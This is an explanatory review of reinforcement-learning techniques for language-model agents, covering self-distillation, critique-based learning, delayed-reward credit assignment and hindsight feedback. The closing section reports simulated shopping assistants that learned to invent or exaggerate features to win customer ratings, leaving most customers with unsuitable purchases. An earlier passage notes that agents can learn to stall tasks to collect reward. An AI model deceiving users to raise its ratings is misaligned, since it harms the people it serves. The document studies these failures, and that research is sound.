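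Such a policy doesn't depend on what the world looks like. After training on a racing game seen from above, it drove in a three-dimensional version of the game without retraining. It also steered a simulated robot along corridors in scans of real buildings. In a pole-balancing task, the researchers used 100,000 samples to train one network to estimate the reward from an image and another to estimate the full state. The reward-based policy scored 736 using the estimated rewards, while the ordinary policy, using the estimated states, scored 189, about the same as random actions.

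This works only if the reward is dense, meaning that almost any change in the agent's situation changes the reward in an informative way. The racing game's original reward was too sparse, so Byrd and colleagues replaced it with one computed from the car's distance to the next waypoint and its angle to the track. The policy could recover the car's position from this reward because the program that computed it already had access to that position. Training also used an expert policy, which had ordinary observations, to show the agent what to do. Language-model training often has neither a dense reward nor such an expert, and its reward is usually pass or fail.

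### Re-scoring an attempt after the error message

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, propose a method that uses the rest of what the environment returns. They published it in January 2026 under the name Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). For a programming task it works like this:

1. The model writes a program, one token at a time.
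2. The environment runs the program and returns an error message, such as "division by zero", with the line number and the input that caused it.
3. The same model reads the task again, this time with the error message. It writes nothing new. For each position in the original program, it computes the probabilities it would now give to the token there and to the likeliest alternatives.
4. The training algorithm changes the weights so that the model gives probabilities closer to these even when it has no error message.

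The model is the "student" in its first role and the "teacher" in its second, when its input includes the message. If another attempt at the same task succeeded, the teacher's input also includes that attempt.

The method fits into ordinary policy-gradient training because it changes only the advantage, the number that decides how strongly to reinforce a token. Here GRPO appears without its division by the standard deviation:

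GRPO: A = r − average r of the group

SDPO: A(token) = log [π(token | task, feedback, earlier tokens) / π(token | task, earlier tokens)]

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, whereas SDPO gives a token a positive advantage if the feedback makes it more likely and a negative one if the feedback makes it less likely. In one example, the task was to return all the numbers from 1 to n, and the model wrote `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback was "Don't include n." Suppose this lowered the probability of the plus sign from 0.6 to 0.2 and raised that of a closing bracket from 0.1 to 0.5. The plus sign would get an advantage of −1.10 and the bracket +1.61, while the function's name would get an advantage close to 0. SDPO would make this correction even if every attempt in the group had failed, in which case GRPO would make no update.

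Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest-style programming problems. A model with 8 billion parameters reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated attempts. Part of the gain came from the information in the feedback and part from assigning it to individual tokens. When they averaged SDPO's advantages into one number per attempt, accuracy fell but stayed above GRPO's.

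They also varied what the teacher read. After 60 training steps, the student reached 39.9% if the teacher saw only error messages and test output, 42.6% if it saw only successful attempts, and 48.3% if it saw both. So error messages and test output added to what the model could learn from its own successes, but didn't fully replace those successes.

SDPO can work even when the environment returns only a score, because a successful attempt can serve as feedback on the failed ones. On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% across two models, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. Most of that advantage came from one model's chemistry results, where SDPO scored 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. GRPO did better in biology with both models.

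### Practised problems and new ones

In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the models in the LiveCodeBench experiment had trained on every problem in the benchmark, so the result didn't measure accuracy on new problems. Hübotter and colleagues had withheld half of each problem's tests during training, but no whole problems. In October 2026 Adhinarta and colleagues repeated the experiment with half the problems set aside. The table shows how accuracy on those unseen problems changed over 200 training steps, in percentage points.

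| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the practised problems by 18.4 points, even when the tests were new. It was also ahead of GRPO on these problems at 80 steps, the length of the original comparison, but GRPO overtook it on both Qwen models after about 160. SDPO therefore learns quickly, but the models mostly learned how to solve those particular problems. They also wrote fewer distinct solutions to each problem than models trained with GRPO.

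The science results were similar. After training on chemistry, Qwen3-8B answered 77.7% of chemistry questions correctly with SDPO and 68.9% with GRPO. But its average accuracy in the three other sciences and tool use fell by 16.6 points with SDPO and rose by 1.6 with GRPO. SDPO lowered accuracy outside the training subject in four of five such tests.

This doesn't contradict the theory, because Xu and colleagues count the attempts needed to master one task. Their agent faces the same problem each time, so it can stop searching once it sees a demonstration. A coding model will mostly face problems it has never seen, and it can memorise a demonstration without learning anything that helps it solve them.

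Hübotter and colleagues also ran SDPO on single questions, where specialising does no harm because the aim is to solve only that question. They updated the model after each batch of failures. On nine very hard questions, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for sampling repeatedly from the unchanged model and 35.6% for keeping the feedback in a long conversation. On 78% of the hard questions in the study, the initial teacher never produced a correct program after reading the feedback, yet its re-scoring was still good enough to guide the search.

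### Critiques and hints

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) is a better test of whether informative feedback helps beyond the attempt it describes. In training, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answers a question, a Qwen model with 235 billion critiques the answer, and the Llama model revises it. The Llama model is then tested on its first answer, without the critic.

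Song and colleagues tried two ways of learning from the critiques. In self-distillation, the model learns to give the revised answer directly from the original question. The update is proportional to the reward for the revision minus the average reward for first attempts. GRPO would normally subtract the average for the revisions instead, but that can erase the signal. If 95% of revisions are correct, all eight in a group will be correct about two-thirds of the time, and the update will then be zero even if every first attempt was wrong. In feedback modelling, the model keeps its usual reward but also learns to predict the critique. The table gives the accuracy of first answers.

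| Test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with critiques in the prompt | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

The first three tests are logic and planning puzzles. Except on Binary Matrix, letting the model read critiques during GRPO training did not improve its first answers, because it learned to use a critique when it had one. For MATH500, the model trained on a different collection of problems, and the gains over GRPO were much smaller, at two to four points. They still suggest that critiques can teach something that carries over to other problems.

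The study also included the control that the aiming task lacked: the researchers kept the self-distillation algorithm but replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. The model then learned less, so the content of the critiques mattered. Some of that content may have come from the critic's own skill, though, since the critic was nearly thirty times the size of the learner. A company whose agent is already the strongest model available couldn't count on the same help.

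Informative feedback should help most when success is rare. Song and colleagues show that if a model succeeds on a fraction ε of its attempts, it needs on the order of 1/ε attempts to estimate even one component of the policy gradient reliably. At the initial success rate on Binary Matrix, that is about 1,000 attempts. But each failed attempt can produce a critique.

Much of the feedback an agent gets outside a laboratory contains no correction. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the information in an agent's next state, such as a user's reply or a tool's output, into evaluative and directive signals. "Thanks, looks good" is evaluative because it shows only how well the agent did, while "You should have checked the file first" is also directive because it shows what to change. A judge model scores each turn as +1, 0 or −1 and condenses any useful correction into a short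 hint. The agent's model then re-scores its response with the hint in its context, as in SDPO, and a hybrid method adds the resulting update to a GRPO update from the scores.

Wang and colleagues tested the methods with three simulated users who had unstated preferences. A student wanted homework that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The researchers counted the sessions before the agent's first response satisfied the user three times in a row. When one model learned from all three users, the hybrid method took 10.3 sessions on average and GRPO, which uses only scores, took 14.1. Learning from hints alone took 29.7, more than twice as many as GRPO. A hint contains more information than a score, but the agent gets a score on every turn and a hint on only some turns.

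The quality of the hints also mattered. The method generates several candidates and picks the one that changes the model's most likely tokens the least. With a larger model, this took about 12.5 sessions. Picking a candidate at random took 16.1, slightly more than the 15.8 for GRPO without hints. For agents that each learned from one user, the hybrid method took 15.0 sessions, about the same as the 15.1 for Mem0, which stores notes about the user and doesn't change the model's weights. The preferences were simple enough to check by length, formatting or stock phrases, so the experiment doesn't show how well hints would teach an agent a real user's taste.

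### When a better-informed teacher makes the agent worse

A full demonstration can harm an agent's mathematical reasoning, even though in the theory it is the best feedback an agent can get. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a model 100 problems that it usually got wrong. Without help, it wrote about 13,000 tokens per answer, including 183 words that often signal doubt, such as "wait" and "perhaps". With a full solution in view, it wrote 1,900 tokens, including nine such words. A student model that imitates these shorter answers learns to write as if it already had the solution, and becomes less likely to catch its own mistakes.

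Kim and colleagues then trained the model on 800 correct answers written without help and, separately, on 800 written with the solution in view. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition was 54.8% before training. It stayed almost unchanged after training on the first set, at 51.0%, but fell to 20.2% after training on the second. Both sets contained only correct answers, so the difference must come from how the answers were written. SDPO with a full solution in the teacher's prompt lowered AIME accuracy by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. The drop was smaller when the teacher saw the final write-up without the reasoning behind it.

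Hübotter and colleagues had counted shorter answers as a benefit. In their chemistry example, a GRPO-trained model used 5,549 tokens, wrote "Wait" 25 times and still chose the wrong option, while the SDPO-trained model answered correctly in 764 tokens. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of tasks. If the questions resemble each other, a model can leave out expressions of doubt and answer faster, but it needs them on varied or unfamiliar problems.

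*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) finds that models whose teacher saw a reference solution began to mention a "reference solution" that wasn't in their own prompt. They did this more often as training went on, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined. Robert and Qader (2026) review this family of methods in *One Symptom, Three Levers* and identify its main failure as collapse, a progressive narrowing of the lines of reasoning that a model can produce. They describe three things that a designer can adjust to control collapse: what the teacher sees, how the signal weights each token, and how the teacher changes during training.

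Self-distillation can also fail because of its objective, even when the teacher is better than the student. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove this for a choice among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. Suppose the student chooses them 10%, 60% and 30% of the time, for an average reward of 0.4, and the teacher 60%, 1% and 39%, for an average of 0.605. The student is 60 times as likely as the teacher to choose the middle action, so SDPO's objective reduces that action's probability the most. The other two actions both gain probability, but the worst gains more because the student already chooses it three times as often as the best. After a small idealised update, the probabilities are about 10.4%, 58.9% and 30.7%, and the average reward has fallen to 0.398.

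If the teacher stayed fixed, repeated updates in this example would first lower the student to about 0.38, then eventually raise it to 0.605. In SDPO the teacher changes with the student, so the student isn't guaranteed to reach even 0.605.

The other failure concerns early decisions. SDPO compares the student and teacher at each token, taking the earlier tokens as given, so it doesn't account for how an early choice can lead to later disagreement between them. Agrawal and colleagues construct a two-step problem where the two disagree on only one branch. The token-by-token update provides no signal for the first decision, and the student ends with an average reward of 1/3. An update that passes later disagreement back to the first decision reaches 2/5.

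The paper's own method, DistIL, addresses both problems. It raises each token's probability in proportion to the teacher's probability for it, which moves the student directly towards the teacher. In the three-action example, a small update of the same size would raise the average reward to 0.402. DistIL also adds a term that credits early tokens with the disagreement that follows them. On science questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% with DistIL, 73.0% with SDPO and 71.1% with the better of two GRPO versions, though the questions came from the subjects the model had trained on.

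A harder test used 738 mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 512 attempts. GRPO learned nothing from them. DistIL's teacher could read the correct solutions, and the trained models improved on separate competition problems. For the smaller model, DistIL beat the next-best method by 3.8 points on AIME 2025. Robert and Qader note that AIME has only thirty questions, so one question is worth more than three points.

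DistIL's guarantee still assumes that the feedback makes the teacher better than the student. Hübotter and colleagues warn that a model may not learn through SDPO if the feedback is uninformative or misleading, and that a weak model may make poor use of good feedback. With one 1.5-billion-parameter model, SDPO did worse than GRPO. One remedy is to keep the score in the update, since a test result doesn't depend on how well the model interprets an error message. A mixture of the two methods, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's advantage, did much better than SDPO alone on a 0.6-billion-parameter model but slightly worse on larger ones.

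## How does delay affect which actions an agent learns to repeat?

People use "delayed reward" for three situations that differ in how hard credit assignment is, meaning how hard it is to work out which actions led to a result. In the first, feedback arrives late but is linked to a specific action, as when a crash report includes the number of the faulty edit. In the second, feedback arrives late and can no longer be matched to an action, as when a company sees only the total number of complaints each day. In the third, a long chain of actions produces a single result, as when an agent runs a hundred commands before its tests pass.

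### Late feedback that names its action

Researchers have analyzed the harm from delay most fully for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among K options, called arms, and each choice affects only its own reward. The repair agent would face such a problem if it had to learn which of ten standard fixes for a memory leak works best.

Without delay, standard algorithms keep the regret over T rounds to the order of √(KT log T). Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay adds to this regret instead of multiplying it, provided that each arm's average reward stays the same. Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, give the resulting bound as

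√(KT log T) + K · E[τ]

where E[τ] is the expected delay in rounds. With ten arms and an average delay of 100 rounds, the second term is 1,000. If we ignore constants, the first term is about 3,400 after 100,000 rounds and 40,000 after 10 million, so the delay's share of the total falls from 23% to 2%.

One of the algorithms illustrates why delay does so little harm. It keeps a queue of arrived rewards for each arm and uses an ordinary bandit algorithm to choose arms. When the ordinary algorithm chooses an arm, it receives a reward from that arm's queue. If the queue is empty, the learner plays the arm until a reward from it arrives. The ordinary algorithm therefore learns as it would without delay, and the only loss comes from the extra plays made while waiting.

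Joulani and colleagues found that delay multiplies regret in adversarial problems, where rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round. A report on last month's repair is as useful as a fresh one if the software hasn't changed, but it may be worthless if the software has. A company can avoid the wait by scoring repairs before their consequences are known, though this changes what the agent learns.

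### Late feedback that has lost its link

Pike-Burke and colleagues studied a learner that sees only the sum of the rewards that arrive in each round, without knowing how many there are or which actions produced them. An advertiser is in this position if it can count the day's sales but can't trace them to particular adverts.

Their algorithm recovers the link by changing arms rarely:

1. It plays each remaining arm many times in a row and averages what arrives during that stretch.
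2. It drops any arm whose average is below the best one by more than a set tolerance.
3. It halves the tolerance.
4. It plays one surviving arm for a while and ignores the results, so that late rewards from the last phase don't distort the next one.

The regret is then of the order of √(KT log K) + K · E[τ], so pooling the rewards adds essentially nothing to the regret caused by delay. Unlike the queueing algorithm, however, this one needs the expected delay, or a bound on it, as an input. This regret guarantee also requires a known maximum delay of at most √(T/K) rounds, which is 100 in the example with ten arms and 100,000 rounds. If only the expected delay is available, the guarantee is weaker, with the delay term multiplied by log T.

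*Stochastic Bandits with Delayed Composite Anonymous Feedback* (Garg and Akash, 2019) extends the method to rewards that arrive in pieces over up to d rounds, as the benefits of a medicine might. If the learner plays an arm k times in a row, only the rewards near the start and end of that stretch get mixed with those of other arms. For rewards between 0 and 1, the resulting error in the arm's estimated average is at most d/k. With d = 20 and k = 1,000, the error is at most 0.02.

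The repair company could apply the same idea by having the agent use one method for several weeks before trying another. If the agent switched methods every day, it would be hard to tell from the daily complaint totals which method worked better. Pike-Burke and colleagues say that the problem would be hopeless for a learner that couldn't choose its own actions and had no other information about where the rewards came from.

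An agent whose actions change its situation can't use this trick directly, because it can't stay in one state and repeat one action. *Reinforcement Learning with Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2023) solves an easier version in which the rewards arrive pooled by state. For example, a shopping site might know how much a customer spent on computers without knowing which list of adverts prompted the spending. The paper's algorithm keeps to one action per state for long periods. Delay again adds a separate term to the reward lost while learning, but this term is of the order of d(SA)³, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. With ten states and five actions, (SA)³ is 125,000. The paper leaves the fully anonymous version open.

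### One result for a hundred steps

Language-model agents usually get one score at the end of an attempt, so the company training them doesn't know which steps mattered.

Suppose each of 100 steps adds independent noise with a variance of 1 to the return, and the company wants to find out whether a particular action raises the return by 1. It compares n attempts that include the action with n attempts that don't. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of

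√(2 × 100 / n)

An effect of 1 equals two standard errors when n is 800. If the company could score that step alone, the 100 in the formula would become 1, and eight trials of each kind would be enough.

A pass-or-fail score is less noisy overall, since its variance is at most 0.25, but a single step seldom changes it much. By the same standard, detecting that an action raises the pass rate from 50% to 51% takes 20,000 attempts with the action and 20,000 without it.

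With fewer attempts, training gives much of the credit to the wrong steps. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* describes the two errors that result from giving every step the final score. The first is that training reinforces useless steps that happen to occur in successful attempts. If the repair agent listed the same folder twice before finding the right fix, it becomes more likely to list folders twice. Training also suppresses useful steps in failed attempts, so if the agent found the faulty function and then broke something else, it becomes less likely to look in the right place.

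These errors average out in the long run. A step that makes no difference occurs equally often in comparable successes and failures, so its updates cancel. This may take thousands of attempts, and even then the agent may keep a harmless but useless step, since an undiscounted final score does not penalize it.

Discounting reduces the noise from later steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the 100 steps contribute a total variance of about 43 instead of 100, so about 350 trials of each kind would be enough to detect an immediate effect. But a reward 500 steps away keeps only 0.66% of its value (0.99⁵⁰⁰). If the repair agent deletes a backup at step 10 and needs it at step 510, the loss barely changes the discounted return from step 10.

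### Moving the reward to the step that earned it

Many algorithms estimate the expected return of each action, and *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) shows how delay harms the two standard ways of doing this. One of them, Monte Carlo learning, averages complete returns. The average is unbiased, but each return includes the noise of everything that happened after the action. A random reward at the end also makes the estimate noisier for every earlier situation that could lead to it. If each situation has two possible predecessors, there can be 1,024 such situations ten steps back.

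Temporal-difference learning avoids much of this noise by updating the estimate for each step from the current estimate for the next step. But those estimates start out wrong, and in the basic version information about a final reward moves back only one step per attempt. If all estimates start at zero and the learning rate is α, the first update i steps before the end is αⁱ⁺¹ times the reward. With α = 0.1 and i = 10, that is one hundred-billionth of the reward. Later updates add to it, but Arjona-Medina and colleagues conclude that the number of updates needed to correct the bias grows exponentially with the delay when the agent's path varies between attempts. Some algorithms use eligibility traces, which pass a reward back to many earlier steps at once, but the share passed back shrinks with each step. At a common setting of 0.9 per step, 0.5% remains after 50 steps.

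RUDDER pays the final reward in instalments during the attempt. The instalments always add up to the original total, so every policy keeps the same expected return and the best policy stays the best. In the ideal version, the average instalment for a step is

q(sₜ, aₜ) − q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

where q is the expected final return after taking action a in state s. Whatever the agent does now, the instalments still to come then average zero, so it can judge an action by the immediate payment alone. For a pass-or-fail reward, q is the probability of success and each instalment is the change in that probability. The first step receives its whole q, and a last payment covers the gap between the final prediction and the actual result.

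Here is how this might work for two attempts by the repair agent, with invented probabilities:

| Successful attempt | Chance of success | Payment | Failed attempt | Chance of success | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the bug report | 0.30 | +0.30 | Reads the bug report | 0.30 | +0.30 |
| Finds the faulty function | 0.50 | +0.20 | Finds the faulty function | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| Corrects it | 0.90 | +0.40 | Rewrites the wrong line | 0.10 | −0.40 |
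| Opens an unrelated file | 0.90 | 0 | Opens an unrelated file | 0.10 | 0 |
| Tests pass | 1 | +0.10 | Tests fail | 0 | −0.10 |

In both attempts, the agent receives a reward of 0.20 for finding the faulty function and none for opening the unrelated file. The rewards still total 1 for the successful attempt and 0 for the failed one.

In practice RUDDER has to estimate these values, so it trains an LSTM, a neural network with a memory, to predict the final return at every step of completed attempts. The change in the prediction from one step to the next becomes the reward. If a late state records everything that mattered, the network could predict the return from that state alone and give no credit to the action responsible. To prevent this, RUDDER gives the network the differences between consecutive steps as input. Because RUDDER adjusts the last reward to make the total match the actual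 return, bad predictions can slow learning but can't change which policy is best.

In one test problem from the RUDDER paper, the short-term reward favors the wrong moves. An agent that makes the right first two moves loses 50 points at step 2 and gains 150 at step 20, while any other opening earns 50 at step 2 and nothing later. As the delay grew, RUDDER learned the right opening exponentially faster than temporal-difference learning and several methods that add hand-designed rewards. But the researchers built this problem to expose the weaknesses of those methods.

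On 52 Atari games the advantage was smaller. With RUDDER, the agent learned faster than without it on 32 games and slower on 20, and its final scores were higher on 29 and lower on 23. RUDDER helped most on games with long delays, such as Bowling, where the score arrives at the end. Its LSTM network processed the games in chunks of 500 frames, which limited how far back it could move a reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the LSTM has trouble with very long sequences and that its errors can create spurious rewards.

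### When the final result is enough

Developers who train models to reason have to decide whether to pay people to mark every step (process reward) or only check the final answer (outcome reward). Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that final results can be enough when a learner has a fixed collection of recorded attempts. The learner looks for a reward for each step such that the rewards in each attempt add up as closely as possible to its recorded total. It can then give these rewards to any algorithm that expects one per step. With n attempts of H steps each, the error in a policy's estimated return is at most of the order of

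√(H³ · C · log|R| / n)

Here |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and C measures how well the recorded attempts cover what the new policy would do. Each action in each state has a ratio of how often the new policy would take it to how often it occurs in the records, and C is the largest of these ratios.

Surprisingly, C concerns single steps. Researchers had generally expected the ratio for the whole sequence to matter, since the score covers the whole sequence. Suppose the recorded agent chose between two options at random at each of ten steps, the choices didn't affect later states, and the new policy always takes the first option. The ratio for any one step is 2, but the ratio for the whole sequence is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

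The smaller number is enough because different attempts pass through the same states. If the fitted rewards are too high for the first half of an attempt and too low for the second, the errors may cancel in its total. But they show up when another attempt combines the same first half with a different second half. Errors that cancel in every combination don't matter, because every total is still right.

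This result is weaker for language-model agents than it may seem. The bound still contains H³, which is a million for an attempt of 100 steps. That is only an upper limit, but it doesn't rule out the hundredfold gap in the noise example. The argument also requires different attempts to pass through the same states. If the state is all the text so far, two attempts that differ by one token never share a state again, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then becomes essentially the ratio for whole sequences. The repair agent would come closer to meeting this requirement if its state could be defined as the current code, since many sequences of edits lead to the same code.

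Jia and colleagues also consider learners that can restart from the middle of an attempt. The repair company could restore a saved copy of the code, let the agent finish the job several times from there, and see how much an edit changed the success rate. An action's advantage is its expected gain over what a given policy would normally do in that state. Jia and colleagues prove that using the advantage as the reward for each step leads to the same best policy as using the final reward.

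Using the expected return as the reward for each step can teach an agent to delay finishing a task. An agent rewarded at every step with its current chance of success could collect more reward by staying at 90% for ten steps than by finishing in two. The advantage and RUDDER's redistributed rewards avoid this by rewarding increases in the expected return.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that collect their own data. Rewarding only the final result is again nearly as good as rewarding every step, provided some fixed mixture of experience would cover reasonably well everything the agent's possible policies might encounter. The agent then needs at most about H times as many attempts as a comparable algorithm that sees a reward for every step. But it has to learn the rewards and the values of actions together. If it fits the rewards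 first and then plans its exploration around them, it can get stuck making attempts that teach it nothing.

Learning from only the final result can take exponentially more attempts, even in a problem with two steps. In one constructed example where the reward depends on d features, an agent that sees the reward for each step needs about d²/ε² attempts to get within ε of the best policy, while an agent that sees only the sum of the two rewards needs a number that grows exponentially with d, even to get within 0.1.

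A simplified example shows how adding rewards together can hide useful information. An agent picks a direction in a space with many dimensions, and x measures how closely it matches a hidden direction. The first step gives a reward of x, plus a bonus if x is very high, and the second gives −x. An agent that sees both rewards learns x on every attempt and can work its way towards the hidden direction. If it sees only the total, it gets 0 until it happens to pick a direction very close to the hidden one, and the number of directions it may have to try grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

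An agent can learn from final results alone when it can gather experience of everything that matters. When there are too many possibilities for that, it has to rely on patterns in the rewards, and adding the rewards together can erase those patterns.

### Using the environment's replies to divide the credit

SDPO uses the environment's replies to re-score individual tokens. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* presents a simpler method, EFCA, published in August 2026, which uses them to adjust how much of the final reward each step receives:

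Cₜ = α · (feedback credit) + β · (history credit)

wₜ = 1 + λCₜ, kept within fixed limits

new return = wₜ × ordinary return

The feedback credit is a score of +1, 0 or −1, assigned by matching the reply against lists of phrases. The history credit is −1 if the last few replies all scored −1, a smaller penalty if none of them scored +1, and 0 otherwise. An agent that keeps trying to open a locked cupboard would therefore get negative credit of both kinds.

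The best results came with α = 1.5, β = 0.8 and λ = 0.4. With those settings, and before the limits apply, a step has a weight of 1.6 if its reply is good and 0.4 if it is bad. If the bad reply ends an unbroken run of bad replies, the weight is 0.08.

EFCA therefore reduces the credit that useless steps get in successful attempts. It helps much less with useful steps in failed attempts. If a failure earns 0, every step's ordinary return is 0, and multiplying it by a weight still gives 0. If failures earned a negative reward, a higher weight would punish the useful steps more. RUDDER avoids this problem because it adds and subtracts rewards instead of multiplying them.

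The EFCA experiments used ALFWorld, a simulated household, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site, with models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. GraphGPO, the main competing method, also assigns different credit to different steps, but it infers that credit from final outcomes.

| Test | Model | GRPO | GraphGPO | EFCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld success | 1.5B | 77.9% | 92.7% | 95.3% |
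| ALFWorld success | 7B | 83.3% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| WebShop task score | 1.5B | 84.7 | 89.3 | 89.8 |
| WebShop task score | 7B | 84.3 | 86.9 | 89.1 |
| WebShop success | 1.5B | 71.4% | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| WebShop success | 7B | 75.0% | 80.3% | 78.9% |

The WebShop task score measures how well the purchase matches the customer's request. EFCA's purchases matched slightly better on average, but GraphGPO succeeded more often. GraphGPO achieves most of the improvement over GRPO without reading the replies, so most of that improvement comes simply from giving steps different credit. EFCA's clearest leads over GraphGPO are 2.6 points on ALFWorld with the smaller model and 2.1 points on the WebShop task score with the larger one. The other four differences, including both of GraphGPO's leads in WebShop success, are smaller than the standard deviation the paper lists for at least one of the two methods.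 The paper took the other methods' scores from earlier publications.

The paper also reports gains over HGPO, the method EFCA builds on. But it lists identical HGPO scores, including standard deviations, for the two model sizes, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

The two kinds of credit seem to help only when used together. On ALFWorld, the method scored 95.3% with both, 91.0% with only the feedback credit, 91.4% with only the history credit, and 92.0% with no reweighting. Doubling the weight on history from its best value lowered the score to 89.9%, so the penalties need careful tuning.

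### Giving the agent more guidance while it trains

None of this helps much if the agent never succeeds, because there is then no reward to divide. *Environments as Scaffold* (Yuan, Jin and Cao, September 2026) keeps the reward the same but changes the information the agent gets from the environment during training. It adds either action guidance, which suggests a next step such as entering the laboratory, or extra observations, such as a note that part of a circuit still has no power.

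In a pilot study, guidance worked best in the first few steps of an attempt and early in training, while extra observations worked best later in both. The main experiments therefore used guidance for the first 100 training steps and extra observations for the next 100. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters using GRPO and two related algorithms, then tested them without either kind of help. Across text-based science experiments and tasks that require software tools, the average score rose by 2.8 percentage points, with gains of 0.7 to 4.6 points for individual combinations of model and algorithm.

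Some models also learned unwanted habits from the extra feedback. On tool tasks where the user had left out necessary information, all three versions of the smaller model scored 2 to 7 points lower. Yuan and colleagues suspect that these versions had learned to follow cues when they should have asked for clarification. None of the larger models scored lower on those tasks.

In another test, Yuan and colleagues had a model trained with the additions predict what ordinary file commands would print. It increasingly predicted the enriched output, which included the current folder's full path, even though the ordinary commands don't print it. They take this as evidence that the model had absorbed the feedback into its weights, but it had also learned something false about the environment where it would have to work.

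The additions have to be the same for every attempt in a group. If only some attempts receive a hint, GRPO's comparison between them partly measures the effect of the hint. In experiments where the feedback varied within groups, performance swung sharply during training. The additions didn't help on AppWorld, a harder set of tasks that involve using several apps, and neither model ever earned a positive reward there.

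## What do agents learn when they are scored before the consequences are known?

The repair company may not want to wait three weeks for complaints before it scores a patch. A reviewer could score each patch on the day the agent submits it, but the reviewer would have to predict how the patch will turn out, and the agent's account of its work can influence that prediction. If the company waits, it can score the outcome. Training then reinforces whatever earlier actions led to a good outcome, including actions the reviewer would have rejected.

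### Ratings that depend on a forecast

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, study the first risk in assistants that advise customers. Companies usually ask for a rating when the conversation ends, before the customer has used the product. The paper distinguishes two ways of valuing what the assistant said, which in simplified notation are

foresight value = Σ b(s|m) · U(d, s)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) · U(d, s)

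Here m is the assistant's message, d is the customer's decision after reading it, and U(d, s) is how well that decision serves the customer if the world is in state s. Both sums run over the possible states. In the foresight value, b(s|m) is the probability the customer assigns to state s after reading the message. In the hindsight value, P(s) is the probability of state s according to a world model, a program that predicts outcomes without taking the conversation as input.

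Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. If the assistant admits this, the customer buys nothing, and both the foresight value and the hindsight value are 0. If the assistant claims that the cheapest set has 8K, the customer buys it. The purchase is worth 1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false. A customer who is 90% sure of the claim expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the lie has a higher foresight value than the truth, as it does whenever the customer thinks the claim is more likely true than false. The lie's hindsight value is −1 if the world model has access to the set's resolution.

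The world model can make mistakes without bringing back the incentive to lie. If it assigned a 20% probability to the set having 8K, the lie would score −0.6, and the assistant couldn't raise that score by lying more convincingly.

### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

Liang and colleagues tested this in three simulated settings: an online shop, restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing a course. Every task offered three options, each with a price and eight features. The assistant could see all the features, but the customer had to ask about them. The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, judged the service and simulated the outcomes.

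The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each setting. In each comparison, a simulated customer consulted the assistants of two shops, made its decisions and said which shop had served it better. The customer gave this judgment right after deciding under immediate feedback, but under partial hindsight it first found out whether its purchase met its requirement. The researchers then trained the assistants on these comparisons with two standard methods: PPO, which first learns a reward model, and DPO, which doesn't need one.

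True utility was measured separately from satisfaction. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought an unsuitable product scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,860 when the cheapest suitable option cost $1,438 scored 0.77. The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B trained with PPO, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

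| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Since only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, a utility of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their needs. Satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell, because the assistant learned to invent or exaggerate good features and leave out bad ones. DPO with immediate feedback lowered utility somewhat less, to −0.51. The same pattern appeared when Llama-3-8B gave advice on restaurants and courses.

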